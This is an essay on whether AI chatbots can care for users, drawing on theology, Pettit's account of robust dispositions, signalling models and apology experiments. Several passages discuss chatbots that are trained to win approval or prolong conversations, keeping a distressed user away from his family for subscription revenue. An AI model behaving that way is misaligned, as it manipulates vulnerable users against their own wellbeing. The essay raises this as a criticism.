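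The German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann rejected the doctrine that God can't suffer in *The Crucified God* (1972). He argued that a God who can't suffer can't love either, because loving someone means letting oneself be affected by what happens to them. He held that God freely accepts suffering out of love, above all at the crucifixion, rather than suffering from weakness or against his will as we do.

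In *Does God Suffer?* (2000), the Catholic theologian Thomas Weinandy defends the classical view that God does not suffer. He argues that God's love is already complete, so suffering could add nothing to it. In his view, people in trouble need someone who wants their good and acts to bring it about, and the helper's own pain does not make them better off. Kant would probably have agreed, since he distinguished love that belongs to the will from love that belongs to feeling, and thought only the first could be a duty. Weinandy does hold that the Son of God suffered as a human being, so his view still gives believers someone who has known pain.

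Weinandy's argument that love doesn't require suffering is stronger than Moltmann's argument that it does, although Moltmann describes something that many people want, which is for a friend to be at least a little shaken by their bad news. A neighbour who could no longer feel fear or grief after a brain injury might still sit with a sick man every afternoon because she wanted him to recover. It would be odd to say that she didn't care about him.

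We can say this about the neighbour because we know she wants something for the father. Moltmann and Weinandy likewise agree that God wants the good of each person, but disagree about what else love requires. Nobody has established that a chatbot wants anything for its users. If none does, chatbots don't care about us because they lack a will, not because they can't suffer or die.

### Whether care means being chosen over others

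Even a being with a will of its own might care for so many people that its care for each meant little. This suggests an argument from selection:

1. To care for someone, in the sense that matters most to us, is to choose that person over others.
2. A chatbot that answers everyone at once doesn't choose anyone over others.
3. So nobody receives this kind of care from a chatbot.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) shows why people find this convincing. Theodore, a lonely man who writes letters for other people, falls in love with Samantha, an AI operating system. When he asks whether she is talking to anyone else, she tells him she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them. She insists this doesn't make her love him any less, and that the heart is not like a box that fills up, but Theodore is devastated.

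When parents have a second child, the first gets less of their time, but their love for the first doesn't fall by half. So love doesn't have to be scarce, even when attention is. Parents also love the child they happen to have, rather than choosing one over other candidates. If care required being chosen over others, parental love would be a poor example of it, but most people would consider it one of the best.

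Theodore has other grounds for complaint. He thought he and Samantha were a couple, and many couples promise to be exclusive, which parents never promise their children. Samantha also hadn't told him about the others. Neither complaint applies to the man at 2 a.m., who knows the chatbot is answering other people and has no reason to mind.

In many settings people don't want to be chosen. A helpline volunteer answers whichever call comes next, and callers don't feel slighted by this. In an emergency department, nurses usually see the patient in most danger first. People in these settings want enough attention, given well, and would be glad if there were plenty for everyone else. If a nurse's care were valuable partly because it was scarce, hiring more nurses would make each patient's care less valuable.

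The comparison with a second child has limits, however. A parent may love two children equally, but she knows both of them, worries about each for different reasons, and would put either before a stranger. It is hard to imagine a parent doing all this for 641 children. A chatbot that would say the same things to anyone who typed the same words doesn't favour its user over a stranger.

A chatbot with a memory can do somewhat better, because it can ask specifically about the father's operation. But if the company copied the man's history into a stranger's account, the stranger would get the same warm question. The friend would not transfer her affection to a stranger merely because he had learned the man's life story. So the argument from selection is right about something people want from friends and partners, which is to matter to someone in particular. This requires some partiality, but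 not a contest for attention that other people lose.

### Whether care must survive a cost

If the man values a reply from the quiet night shift as much as one that cost his friend a night's sleep, it may be because he believes that the friend would have answered anyway. This suggests an argument that needs no actual sacrifice:

1. What we value in someone's care is a disposition to help that would hold even if helping became costly.
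2. A chatbot's disposition to help would not hold if helping became costly to the company that runs it.
3. So a chatbot's help lacks what we value in care, even when every reply is good.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. In *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review of Pettit's 2015 book of the same name, Hurley explains that Pettit sees one structure in friendship, honesty and respect. Each is a rich good that robustly supplies a thin good, meaning it would still do so if circumstances changed. For honesty, the thin good is being told the truth. An opportunist may tell me the truth today because it suits him. An honest person tells me the truth today and would also do so if it were awkward for her, so only she gives me honesty. In friendship, the thin good is favour, meaning the friend takes my side and helps me.

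A robust disposition can still have limits. Pettit allows that other reasons may sometimes outweigh a friend's reason to help, so a friend who stays with her own sick child tonight is still a friend. Long finds a related idea in Aristotle, who says that a temperate person feels no strong temptation but could master it if it arose. Neither Pettit nor Long requires the good person to be struggling now. On this view, the friend's lost sleep matters mainly as evidence of what she is like, which supports the evidential claim more than the constitutive one.

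Chatbots do well on some of these tests. The replies will stay patient even if the man is rude, repeats himself or writes at four in the morning, and few friends' patience is that robust. But these changes don't make helping him any more costly to the chatbot or its provider, so they don't test the second premise. Testing it requires a case in which the man's interests conflict with the company's.

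Suppose a man has been talking to a chatbot for three hours every night since his father went into hospital. His sister lives nearby and is just as worried, and he would do better to ring her. The company that runs the chatbot would rather he kept talking to it, because it wants to keep its subscribers. Whether the chatbot suggests ringing his sister depends on how the company has trained it. Training it to win users' approval or prolong conversations could make that suggestion less likely. The company could instead train it to suggest calling on other people whenever that would help the user, and accept the loss of business.

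Companies do say they want this sort of conduct. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, in which it says it wants Claude to show genuine care and attend to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. The Oxford comment asks whether such language reflects real concern or whether companies are appropriating it. *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* uses the word "care-washing" for affectionate language that hides what a company is doing and who is accountable for it. A constitution is at least a public standard that outsiders can compare with a chatbot's behaviour. The most informative comparisons would be in cases like the sister's, where good advice loses the company money.

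So the second premise may be true of some chatbots and false of others. Even where it is false, Pettit's account raises another problem, because he thinks we value robust dispositions for protecting us from other people's free choices. It is not enough that someone is unlikely to harm me if they keep full control over whether they do. A company that has trained its chatbot to send people back to their families can train the next version differently. This is the power over companions that Lange criticises. The man could be vulnerable to such a change even if he was very unlikely to suffer from it. Laws or binding commitments that stopped the company from making the change would protect him better than its present good intentions.

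Hurley's objection to Pettit applies here too. Pettit is a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results. He compares a moral person to a cowboy who lets the cattle wander and steps in only when one goes off course. Such a person usually acts out of friendship or honesty and consults the general principle only when something seems wrong. Hurley replies that someone who lies whenever a lie would produce better results was never honest in Pettit's sense. Similarly, a company that let its chatbot put users first, but stepped in whenever this reduced its profits, would not have given users the benefit of a robust disposition to help.

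Hurley's main doubt is about the first premise. He imagines a stranger who has been conditioned, by a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange*, to favour him permanently and even more reliably than his friends do. He says he might value this but would not think he had gained a friend. A perfectly trained chatbot would be rather like that stranger. It might pass every test of robustness, including the one about the sister, and still lack whatever makes a friend's loyalty her own.

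The objection works well against Pettit's account of friendship. It matters less to someone who wants dependable help, since the conditioned stranger would be very good to have around in a crisis. For many users, the practical question is whether the chatbot would still help them if doing so conflicted with the company's interests, and they can care about this without wanting the chatbot to be their friend.

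### What service might cost an AI

Most versions of the constitutive claim assume that the chatbot gives nothing up. Suppose instead that a future AI had interests of its own, and that answering frightened people all night was bad for it. If sacrifice made care more valuable, we should welcome this, because the AI would be making a sacrifice for the people it answered.

He would have reason to object if an AI suffered to comfort him. When he realises how tired his friend is, he tells her to go to bed, and a decent friend would mean it. She can also say that she has had enough. An AI that a company had built to answer everyone, and that had no way to stop, would not be giving him a gift. Its suffering would make the comfort worse, just as learning that a cheap shirt was made with forced labour spoils the shirt. A carer's sacrifice can add value, if it ever does, only when the carer is free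 to refuse.

A company might try to avoid the problem by training the AI to enjoy the work. Aristotle's generous man also enjoys giving, but he has come to value generosity through his own upbringing and choices, and he decides whom to help and when. An AI trained to enjoy endless service would look more like Hurley's conditioned stranger. It might not suffer, which would remove one objection, but the man it serves could still wonder whether it was right to make a being with interests of its own and then make it want only to serve him.

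Some philosophers think that worrying about AI welfare does harm. In *Against AI welfare*, Dorsch, Coeckelbergh and colleagues (2025) propose a "Precarity Guideline" that uses observable features to decide who is entitled to care, whereas other approaches emphasise a being's potential for suffering. They also argue that humanitarian crises, biodiversity loss and climate change are further reasons to put living beings before machine learning algorithms. *Steward, but not care for, artificial intelligence* similarly argues that concern for the welfare of code diverts attention from the hidden workers whom the industry leaves traumatised and from the environmental harm of running AI.

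AI care can already burden people such as those workers. Someone may have had to read disturbing messages so that a chatbot could answer the man safely, though that person didn't do it for his sake and perhaps had little choice. The man can object to this without first deciding whether the chatbot has interests. If he later learned that it did, he would have the same kind of complaint on its behalf, and he might reasonably ask the company whether the chatbot was able to stop.

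## Signalling models of how a cost can show care

If the friend's lost sleep matters as evidence of what she is like, we should be able to say what it shows about her and under what conditions. Economists and biologists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly using the examples of job applicants and birds. Their models bear only on cost as evidence, and leave open whether cost makes care valuable in itself.

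### Telling people who care from people who pretend

The man at 2 a.m. can't see how much his friend cares about him, only what she does. A friend who cares will write "I'm here if you want to keep talking", but so may an acquaintance who hopes to borrow money from him. The difference matters when he has to rely on her, for example if his father's operation is on Friday and he must decide whether to count on her to sit with him at the hospital or accept his sister's offer instead. Warm words don't help him decide, because either kind of person can type them.

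A costly signal is an act that is believable because it would not be worthwhile for a sender who lacked the quality it shows. If only people who care perform the act, the outcome is separating, and the recipient can identify them. If everyone performs it, the outcome is pooling, and the recipient learns nothing about who cares.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when such a signal is possible. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer can't tell which is which. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting time and strain as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises an applicant's wage by 1. This would cost a less productive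 applicant 1.5, so she doesn't do it, but it costs a more productive applicant 0.75, so she does. The employer is therefore right to believe that educated applicants are worth more.

Any education requirement between 1 and 2 units sorts the applicants perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no more information and only raises costs for the productive applicants. If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however high that cost was.

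In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) made a similar argument about peacocks. A long tail makes it harder to escape from predators, so a male who survives with one has passed a test that a weaker male would have failed. Zahavi called the tail a handicap and thought that it ruled out bluffing. He later generalised this, arguing that signals must be costly or even wasteful to be reliable. According to *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), most biologists accepted this principle after Alan Grafen published a model in 1990 that he said vindicated it. Penn and Számadó argue that he and his readers misinterpreted the model. In it, any increase in display costs weak males more than strong ones, which is Spence's condition again, and selection favours males who display efficiently.

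Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved that in a wide class of models, whether a signal stays honest depends on what a cheat would lose by cheating, not on what the signal costs honest senders. Sending it may cost them nothing or even benefit them. Even the peacock's train is a poor example of a wasteful signal, since males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones.

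So the friend's lost sleep is evidence of care if someone who didn't care would have gone to bed. The unpleasantness of losing sleep isn't enough, since a night nurse who is paid to sit up loses just as much sleep and shows much less about her feelings for the patient. An act that takes the friend no effort can also be good evidence. If the friend has been worrying about the operation all week, she will remember it on Friday without trying, whereas the acquaintance would have to write it down.

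### A helping game followed by a trust game

In *Cooperating to show that you care*, Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021) built a model in which the hidden quality is how much one person values another. They had in mind the Martu, Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert. Martu women hunt small animals and share the cooked meat so evenly that a good hunter often takes home little of her own catch. The women say they gain friendship and trust. Trust matters because a woman may leave her child, while she hunts, with someone who would rather sleep than watch it. On this account, a hunter who gives away a large share of her catch shows that she values the others and can be relied on. The proportion she gives matters more than the amount, much as Aristotle judged a gift against the giver's means.

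The model has two people, a sender and a recipient, and two stages. In the helping game, the sender can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to herself. In the trust game, the recipient decides whether to trust the sender, knowing whether she helped. If he does, she chooses whether to honour his trust or betray it. Four letters stand for their payoffs in the trust game, and the numbers come from an example worked through below.

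| What happens in the trust game | Sender gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient does not trust | *P* = 0 | *P* = 0 |
| He trusts and she repays | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1 |
| He trusts and she betrays | *T* = 1.5 | *S* = −1 |

Another quantity, *V*, is the sender's stake in the recipient, which only she knows. It measures how much his welfare counts for her relative to her own. At *V* = 1, she values a gain to him as much as the same gain to herself. At 0 she is indifferent to him, and below 0 she is better off when he is worse off.

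We can solve the model by starting with the last decision. If the sender repays his trust, she gets *R* herself and also values his *R* at *V* times its size, which makes *R* + *VR*. If she betrays him, she gets *T* + *VS*. She therefore repays when *R* + *VR* is larger than *T* + *VS*, which rearranges to

*V* > (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

The top of the fraction is what she would gain by betraying him, and the bottom is what he would lose. She needs a large stake to resist a large temptation, but even a modest stake is enough when the temptation is small and giving in would hurt him badly.

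The recipient wants to trust a sender who will repay, because *R* is larger than *P*, and generally doesn't want to trust one who will betray him. So if helping goes with repaying, he should trust those who help.

Now go back to the sender's decision whether to help, supposing that help will earn her his trust. Let *V*ₜ be the stake of a trustworthy sender, who would repay. If she helps, she pays *c*, gets *R*, and values his *b* + *R*. If she doesn't, each of them gets *P*. Helping is worth it to her if *V*ₜ(*b* + *R* − *P*) + (*R* − *P*) is more than *c*. Let *V*ᵤ be the stake of an untrustworthy sender, who would take *T* and leave him with *b* + *S*. Helping is not worth it to her if *V*ᵤ(*b* + *S* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*) is less than *c*. Help is an honest signal when both conditions hold:

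*V*ₜ(*b* + *R* − *P*) + (*R* − *P*) > *c* > *V*ᵤ(*b* + *S* − *P*) + (*T* − *P*).

The cost must be low enough for people who would honour trust to accept it, and high enough to put off people who would betray it. Unlike Spence's applicants, both groups bear the same cost, *c*, but they differ in what they gain from it. Similarly, a hungry chick gains more from being fed than a full one, so begging can be honest even if calling is equally tiring for both.

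### A worked example

A long conversation tonight would benefit the man by *b* = 1. On Friday, if he counts on the sender and she comes, each gains *R* = 1. If he doesn't count on her, each gains *P* = 0. If he counts on her and turns his sister down, but the sender stays at home, he waits alone (*S* = −1) and she keeps both his goodwill and her day off (*T* = 1.5).

She will come on Friday if her stake is above (1.5 − 1)/(1 + 1), which is 0.25. She only has to give his welfare a little more than a quarter of the weight she gives her own to be reliable.

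Suppose that staying up costs *c* = 1.6. A sender who would let him down on Friday gets *V*ᵤ(1 − 1) + 1.5, which is 1.5 whatever her stake. This is less than 1.6, so she goes to bed. A sender who would come on Friday gets 2*V*ₜ + 1, which is more than 1.6 if her stake is above 0.3. The man can therefore trust anyone who stays up. But people with stakes between 0.25 and 0.3 go to bed tonight although they would have come on Friday, so he would be wrong to take their silence as proof that they are unreliable. A higher cost would put off more such people. At *c* = 2 only those with stakes above 0.5 stay up, and at costs above 3 nobody does.

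If a kind reply costs only *c* = 0.1, everyone gains by replying, as long as it earns the recipient's trust. Even the pretender gives up 0.1 to get 1.5. Since everyone replies, a reply is no longer evidence that its sender is trustworthy, and the recipient is left knowing only roughly what share *q* of the people around him are. If he is indifferent to the sender, trusting her brings him 1 with probability *q* and −1 otherwise, so he should trust her only if *q* is more than a half. He still gets the benefit *b* from a kind reply, whoever sends it.

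The cost needed to deter pretenders can depend on their attitude to the man. In this example it doesn't, because the help and the betrayal cancel out for him. If the help were useless to him (*b* = 0), a sender who hated him as much as she loved herself would accept a cost of up to 2.5 for the chance to hurt him, while even the most devoted friend would accept no more than 2. No cost would then deter every enemy without also deterring every friend. If the help were worth more to him (*b* = 2), the hardest pretenders to deter would be those who quite like him, since they would enjoy helping him tonight but would still stay at home on Friday. Deterring all pretenders would then take a cost of 1.75.

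Signals in real life are probably only partly honest too. In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) ran computer simulations in which senders could evolve either highly costly signals that were always honest or less costly signals that were honest only some of the time. The partly honest signals evolved far more often.

At *c* = 1.6, nobody in the example stays up purely for his sake. The conversation is worth 1 to him, so even a sender who valued him as much as herself would not stay up unless she also wanted to be trusted. A friend need not consciously calculate this, just as Spence's applicants need not think of their education as a signal. But the example shows that when help is evidence of care, people may give more of it than concern alone would lead them to give.

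A stake is also not quite the same as affection. Barclay and colleagues count as a stake any way in which one person does better when another does, so a villager has a stake in the soldiers who defend the village. The man can infer from the lost sleep alone that his friend has a reason not to let him down, but not whether the reason is that she loves him or that she depends on him. The model also treats helping and trusting as yes-or-no choices, and Barclay and colleagues leave most of its predictions for others to test.

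### When nobody needs a costly signal

Some people can be relied on without caring much. Suppose the friend's own mother is on the same ward, so the friend will be at the hospital on Friday anyway and would find it awkward to avoid him. Betraying him is now worth less to her than keeping her word. If *T* falls to 0.5, she repays his trust as long as her stake is above −0.25, so only an enemy would betray him, and he can rely on her even if she is indifferent to him. Unless he has enemies, "See you on Friday" is enough reason to trust her. Barclay and colleagues give the example of a village fire, which everyone whose house might burn has a reason to help put out.

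People can also be so close that neither asks for proof. This depends on the recipient's stake in the sender, *V*ᵣ. If she lets him down, he gets *S* and she gets *T*, which he weights by *V*ᵣ, so the outcome is worth *S* + *V*ᵣ*T* to him. He prefers even this to withholding his trust when *V*ᵣ is above (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*), which is two-thirds in the example. A father who lends his daughter money without asking what it is for may be in this position. When *V*ᵣ is positive but below two-thirds, affection still lowers the standard of proof. If everyone sends kind replies and the recipient counts the sender's welfare at half of his own, he should trust her if at least about one sender in seven is trustworthy, rather than the one in two required if he gave her welfare no weight.

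If two people value each other equally, costly signals at *c* = 1.6 therefore belong to the middle of the range, where stakes are between 0.3 and two-thirds. New friends, in-laws and colleagues who are becoming friends probably fall there. A long shared history can also replace the signal, because the man who has known his friend for thirty years already has better evidence than losing one night's sleep would provide.

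### When a friend writes with an AI's help

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain what changes when people can produce thoughtful words without thinking. They call an observable action a "mental proof" if it certifies something about a person's mind that others can't observe. An action can do this through its cost, and attention works well as that cost because each person has only one brain and can't buy more. An action can also do this through knowledge, if it would be very hard for someone who didn't know or understand a certain thing. A sincere apology relies on both, because it takes effort and has to show that the person knows what went wrong.

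AI help weakens cost as evidence only to the extent that it removes the difference between people's costs. In Spence's example, if AI let both groups obtain education for a half per unit, the employer could no longer use education to tell them apart. If it halved both groups' costs instead, the employer could still tell them apart, but would have to ask for between 2 and 4 units rather than between 1 and 2. Writing a consoling message may be closer to the first case. A friend who would once have struggled for half an hour and an acquaintance who would never have bothered can both get a good paragraph by typing one line.

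The best measurements come from an online marketplace for freelance work, where applicants send letters to employers. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models, applicants who put in more effort wrote letters that fitted the job better. More than three-quarters of applications took under two minutes to write and send, so very little effort had been enough to make a letter informative. Among letters written with the marketplace's own AI tool, more effort was associated with a worse fit. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the applicant heard back fell by 52% after the tool arrived. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead.

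Personal messages may lose their value as evidence in the same way. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend after an event they had organised together went badly. Some read an apology and others read a message blaming them, either with or without a note that parts of it "were written with the help of AI". Participants then rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write this way. Dividing the warm person's rating by the sum of the two gives a score, where 0.5 means that the message is no evidence of whether the sender is warm or cold. The apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it.

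The note did not make John seem cold. It raised the score of the blaming message from 0.39 to 0.50, although that change could have been due to chance. In a second study of 280 people, it lowered ratings of John's warmth on a seven-point scale from 5.83 to 4.75 after an apology and from 5.59 to 4.76 after a thank-you, but made no clear difference when he boasted or blamed. When asked why John had used AI, people mostly said that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 coded reasons concerned a lack of regard for the recipient. A signalling model predicts this pattern, because a message that takes little effort is weak evidence of anything about its sender, good or bad. However, John was imaginary and ChatGPT had written all of the messages, including those without the note, so the people who thought better of the unlabelled apology were responding to effort that nobody had made.

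If the friend at 2 a.m. uses AI to write to the man, some of the evidence of her care remains. She is still awake, he can still ask her about it on Friday, and she had to tell the program about last year's scare before it could mention it. But he can't see how long she spent, and once he knows that such help is common, he may doubt even the messages she writes without it.

Someone who receives a consoling message can look for other evidence of care that AI doesn't make easier to produce. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can offer both a written application and something harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. In the model, stronger applicants who want to stand out rely on the trial first. A friend could similarly phone or come to sit in the hospital waiting room. AI could also make things harder for the people who care most. *AI and the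 Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models early careers in which weaker workers who buy AI output raise the standard that the strongest workers must reach to stay ahead of them. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest then work harder than before. If consolation worked in the same way, a devoted friend who once sent a letter might now have to travel to visit in person.

Close friends are the least affected because they demand few signals. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect most of the damage where trust has not yet formed. In one of their examples, a caller to a crisis hotline takes a volunteer's encouragement to mean that someone valued them enough to listen. If the volunteer may have pasted the call into a language model, the caller can no longer draw that conclusion and, without a long friendship to fall back on, may decide that they are alone after all.

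### When the AI is itself the source

A friend who uses AI to reply still has a stake, and the only problem is that it has become harder to see. But when a chatbot replies by itself, we first have to ask whose stake the reply could reveal.

The sender could be the model that writes the reply. If it doesn't care about the man, there is no care to reveal. Even if it does, its replies don't reveal that, because developers have trained it to reply supportively to everybody. A chatbot that cared about him and one that didn't would both answer at 2 a.m. This is pooling by design, meaning that both kinds of chatbot are trained to send the same signal, and better writing would not change that.

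Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, nevertheless propose to apply signalling theory to the wording of chatbots' replies. They suggest three "signal cost proxies": emotional richness, perspective-taking, and tailoring to what the user has said. On their scheme, "Ok, I understand" is a low-cost reply and "I'm really sorry, that must feel overwhelming" is a high-cost one. They would score how much empathy a message calls for and how much the reply supplies, and define

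appropriateness = 10 − |demand − *α* × supply|,

where *α* is a number below 1, because users tend to find chatbots less empathetic than people who write similar things. They have not yet tried this on data.

The proxies measure features of the text, not anything the chatbot gives up, since it can produce either reply about as easily. A person might have had to think harder to write the second, which may be why readers associate it with effort, but a chatbot can exploit that association without making the effort. The scores could still be useful for checking whether a reply fits what someone has said, but the adjustment creates a problem even there. If *α* were 0.8 and a message called for 8 points of empathy, the best reply would supply 10. The formula would therefore reward chatbots for being more effusive than the situation calls for, to offset the adjustment.

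The company that runs the chatbot is a better candidate for the sender, because it makes choices that affect the man and can gain or lose by them. He trusts the company when he confides in its chatbot or relies on the chatbot's advice. The company honours that trust if it keeps his secrets and has trained the chatbot to send him to his sister when that would be better for him, and betrays it if it sells what he has said or trains the chatbot to keep him talking. Its stake in him is his subscription, which he may renew even when he is not well. It has the same stake in its other customers, whereas his friend has a stake in him particularly.

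The company's spending on computing can't distinguish a good provider from a bad one, since both have to pay for the replies. Giving the service away doesn't distinguish them either. In the worked example, a provider that was indifferent to its users and could make 1.5 by exploiting each of them would accept a loss of 1.4 on each to win their trust. A costly act is informative only if a good provider can afford it and an exploitative one cannot. Training the chatbot to end long conversations when the user needs sleep comes closer, because it gives up the income that exploitation would bring, but outsiders would have to be able to check that the company had done it.

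A pledge may work better than a sacrifice. Suppose the company signs a contract to pay users if it ever sells their conversations, and the penalty cuts its gain from betrayal from 1.5 to 0.9. Keeping faith is worth 1, so even a provider with no stake in its users would now do it. A provider that never meant to sell the conversations loses nothing by signing. Számadó and colleagues describe this kind of honest signal, which costs only those who break their word. The pledge depends on someone catching the company, which is easier if it sells data than if it subtly changes how the chatbot talks about bedtime. It gives the man a reason to rely on the company but no reason to think that the company cares about him.

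He may not need one if he only wants to calm down and get to sleep. The trust game becomes serious when he depends on the chatbot for more than comfort, for instance by describing his chest pains to it instead of ringing a doctor. Even then, he needs to know whether it is competent and whose interests it serves, and independent tests would show him that better than any sacrifice.

### Why artificial delays and rationing would not restore the signal

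A company that wanted its chatbot's support to mean more might try to make it scarce. It could have the chatbot wait ten minutes before answering at night, or limit each user to five comforting messages a day. If human attention is evidence of care because it is limited, adding limits might seem to make the chatbot's support evidence of care too.

A delayed reply, however, burdens the man, who lies awake ten minutes longer, while the chatbot loses nothing and the company saves a little on computing. In the models, the sender must bear the cost and be able to refuse it, because bearing it is evidence of care only if a less caring person would have refused. A callous company can program the same delay as easily as a caring one. Users who know the delay is artificial learn nothing from it, and if they take it for thought, the company has deceived them.

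Real waste by the company could carry some information, since in the worked example a cost that is the same for everyone still separates people. If a company publicly destroyed some money for each new user, we could infer that it expected to make at least that much from each of them. But a company that has found a profitable way to exploit lonely people may expect to make more than an honest one. If it were indifferent to its users and could make 3 from betraying each of them, it would destroy up to 3. Destroying money does users no good, so a company with a stake of 0.5 that meant to treat them well would destroy no more than 1.5. The company that destroyed more money could therefore be the one that treats its users worse.

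When a company rations access to an AI, getting access shows only that the user met the company's rule. A user who gets more messages on a more expensive plan can infer only that he has paid more, and a user who reaches the front of a queue can infer only that he has waited. If the company put the most distressed people first, getting an answer would show that he was in great distress. The friend's attention is also limited, but it is evidence of care because she decides for herself who gets it, and she gave it to him.

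A chatbot could send a signal like hers only if it had a limited supply of something that mattered to it and used that supply according to its own preferences. A company might build in the limit, but it would also train the preferences, and could train the chatbot to choose every paying customer. A more predictable effect of a cap of five messages a day is that someone who had used them up by evening would write at 2 a.m. and get no answer.

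## Experiments on cost and effort between people

Signalling models show when a cost could be evidence of care, but not whether people treat it as evidence. Some of the most careful tests of this use apologies, because anyone can say sorry and the victim has to decide whether the offender means it.

### Apologies that cost something

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, reasoned that an offender who wants to keep a friendship will accept a cost that someone planning to exploit the victim would refuse. In three experiments with students in Japan, they tested whether victims see a costly apology as more sincere.

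In the first experiment, students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and failed to return it when they needed it for homework. A week later the friend gave it back and apologised, and in half the versions also bought them lunch. In the second, a friend had caused them trouble, for example by swapping shifts at work just before their exam. In one version the friend went out of their way to apologise, for instance by cancelling a flight and buying a new ticket to come back early. In the other, the friend apologised when the two next happened to meet.

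The third experiment was a game for money with a fictitious partner. Each student believed that the partner was in another room and had split 1,000 yen between the two of them, keeping 800. The student then received a handwritten note that said, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half of the students were told that the partner had paid the experimenters 500 yen to send the note, and the other half were told that sending it had been free.

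In all three experiments, students rated the costly apology as more sincere. The table gives the difference between the two groups' average ratings in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a difference above 0.8 large.

| Cost to the apologiser | What the recipient gained from it | Students | Difference in sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying lunch | A lunch | 60 | 0.88 |
| Changing plans | Usually a quicker apology | 77 | 1.04 |
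| Paying a 500-yen fee | Nothing | 42 | 1.11 |

The lunch experiment doesn't separate cost from benefit, since students may simply have thought better of a friend who fed them. Ohtsubo and Watanabe designed the other two experiments to remove the benefit. The second doesn't remove it entirely, because a friend who hurries back also ends the quarrel sooner. The third does, and its fee changed what students did as well as what they thought. When they could send a complaint, 7 of the 21 who got the free apology did, compared with 1 of the 21 who got the paid apology. That one student added, in effect, that the partner wouldn't really pay.

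But the third experiment has a different weakness. Partners who paid a fee could write their own message, while those who didn't had to copy out a ready-made one. The wording was the same, but some students may have been responding to who had composed the message rather than to the fee. The students also came from a class on evolutionary psychology, where they might have learned the theory behind the experiment.

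Two follow-ups narrow down what people infer from the cost. In one, with 20 people, the partner had supposedly given a low share to two people and paid to apologise to only one of them. The paid apology got an average sincerity rating of 4.56, compared with 3.45 for the free one. The partner had spent the same amount either way, so the difference can't just reflect how generous the partner seemed. Recipients cared that the partner had paid for them rather than for the other person, which fits the idea that people want to matter to someone in particular.

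The other follow-up tested whether victims simply like seeing an offender suffer. An offender who waited for an hour outside the victim's workplace to apologise scored 4.67 for sincerity, and one who apologised without going to any trouble scored 3.83. An offender who lost an hour at a station because of a train accident scored only 3.41. The lost hour raised the sincerity score only when the offender had chosen to give it up. A delay that a company programs into its chatbot's replies is more like the train accident, because the chatbot doesn't choose to wait.

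Later studies have mostly confirmed the main result. In *Are costly apologies universally perceived as being sincere?*, Ohtsubo, Watanabe and colleagues (2012) found the same effect in Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, and among Buddhists, Christians and Muslims. Ohtsubo and Higuchi (2022) ran a much larger, preregistered study with 790 working adults in Japan. In one scenario, your boss shouts at you because of a friend's stream of text messages, and the friend either travels for more than two hours that night to apologise or waits until you next meet. The journey made the friend seem more sincere and seem to value the friendship more. Cost had less influence on forgiveness, accounting for about 7% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with about 21% for sincerity ratings. Ohtsubo and Higuchi had predicted that cost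 would stop affecting forgiveness when the offence was plainly an accident, but their results did not support this.

People who draw this inference may often be right. *Checking Boxes for Making an Apology*, one of several papers on the sender's side, cites earlier work by Ohtsubo and Yagi showing that people are more willing to make a costly apology to a partner they value.

Apologies can also work without compensation. Komiya, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation*, asked 51 American and 50 Japanese students whether they would stay friends with someone who had, for example, stained their book. Compared with doing nothing, saying sorry raised their willingness by 1.69 standard deviations among the Americans and 2.64 among the Japanese. Replacing the book without a word raised it by 1.63 and 1.22. Every student rated all the versions, which probably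 exaggerated the differences, but an apology alone did at least as well as a replacement alone. Komiya and colleagues suggest that words are enough where people expect to go on dealing with each other. This is similar to the signalling model, in which close friends need no proof.

Even a trivial sign of effort can make a message seem more apologetic. Lev‐Ari (2025), in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, compared 50 people's public apologies on social media with their other posts and found that the apologies used words about one letter longer. In a second study, 49 readers ranked closely matched sentences and judged those with longer words more apologetic. "Exceedingly rude", for instance, takes more typing than "very rude". A few extra letters wouldn't deter anyone insincere, so they can't work as a costly signal. Readers were responding to perceived effort, meaning how much work they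 thought went into a message. A machine can increase perceived effort without anyone doing the work, and Lev‐Ari had used ChatGPT to produce the alternative wordings.

### Sacrifices that go unnoticed or cause guilt

The sacrifices in everyday care are often less obvious than those in an apology. Visserman, Impett and colleagues had 426 people in romantic couples report their own and their partner's sacrifices each day. People missed their partner's sacrifices as often as they noticed them. On about half of the occasions when a partner reported no sacrifice, they thought they had seen one. Their gratitude depended on whether they thought their partner had made a sacrifice. So if the friend at 2 a.m. only pretends to have given up sleep, the man will probably be just as grateful. Someone who holds the constitutive claim can reply that his gratitude would be mistaken, though couples seem to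 make this mistake often.

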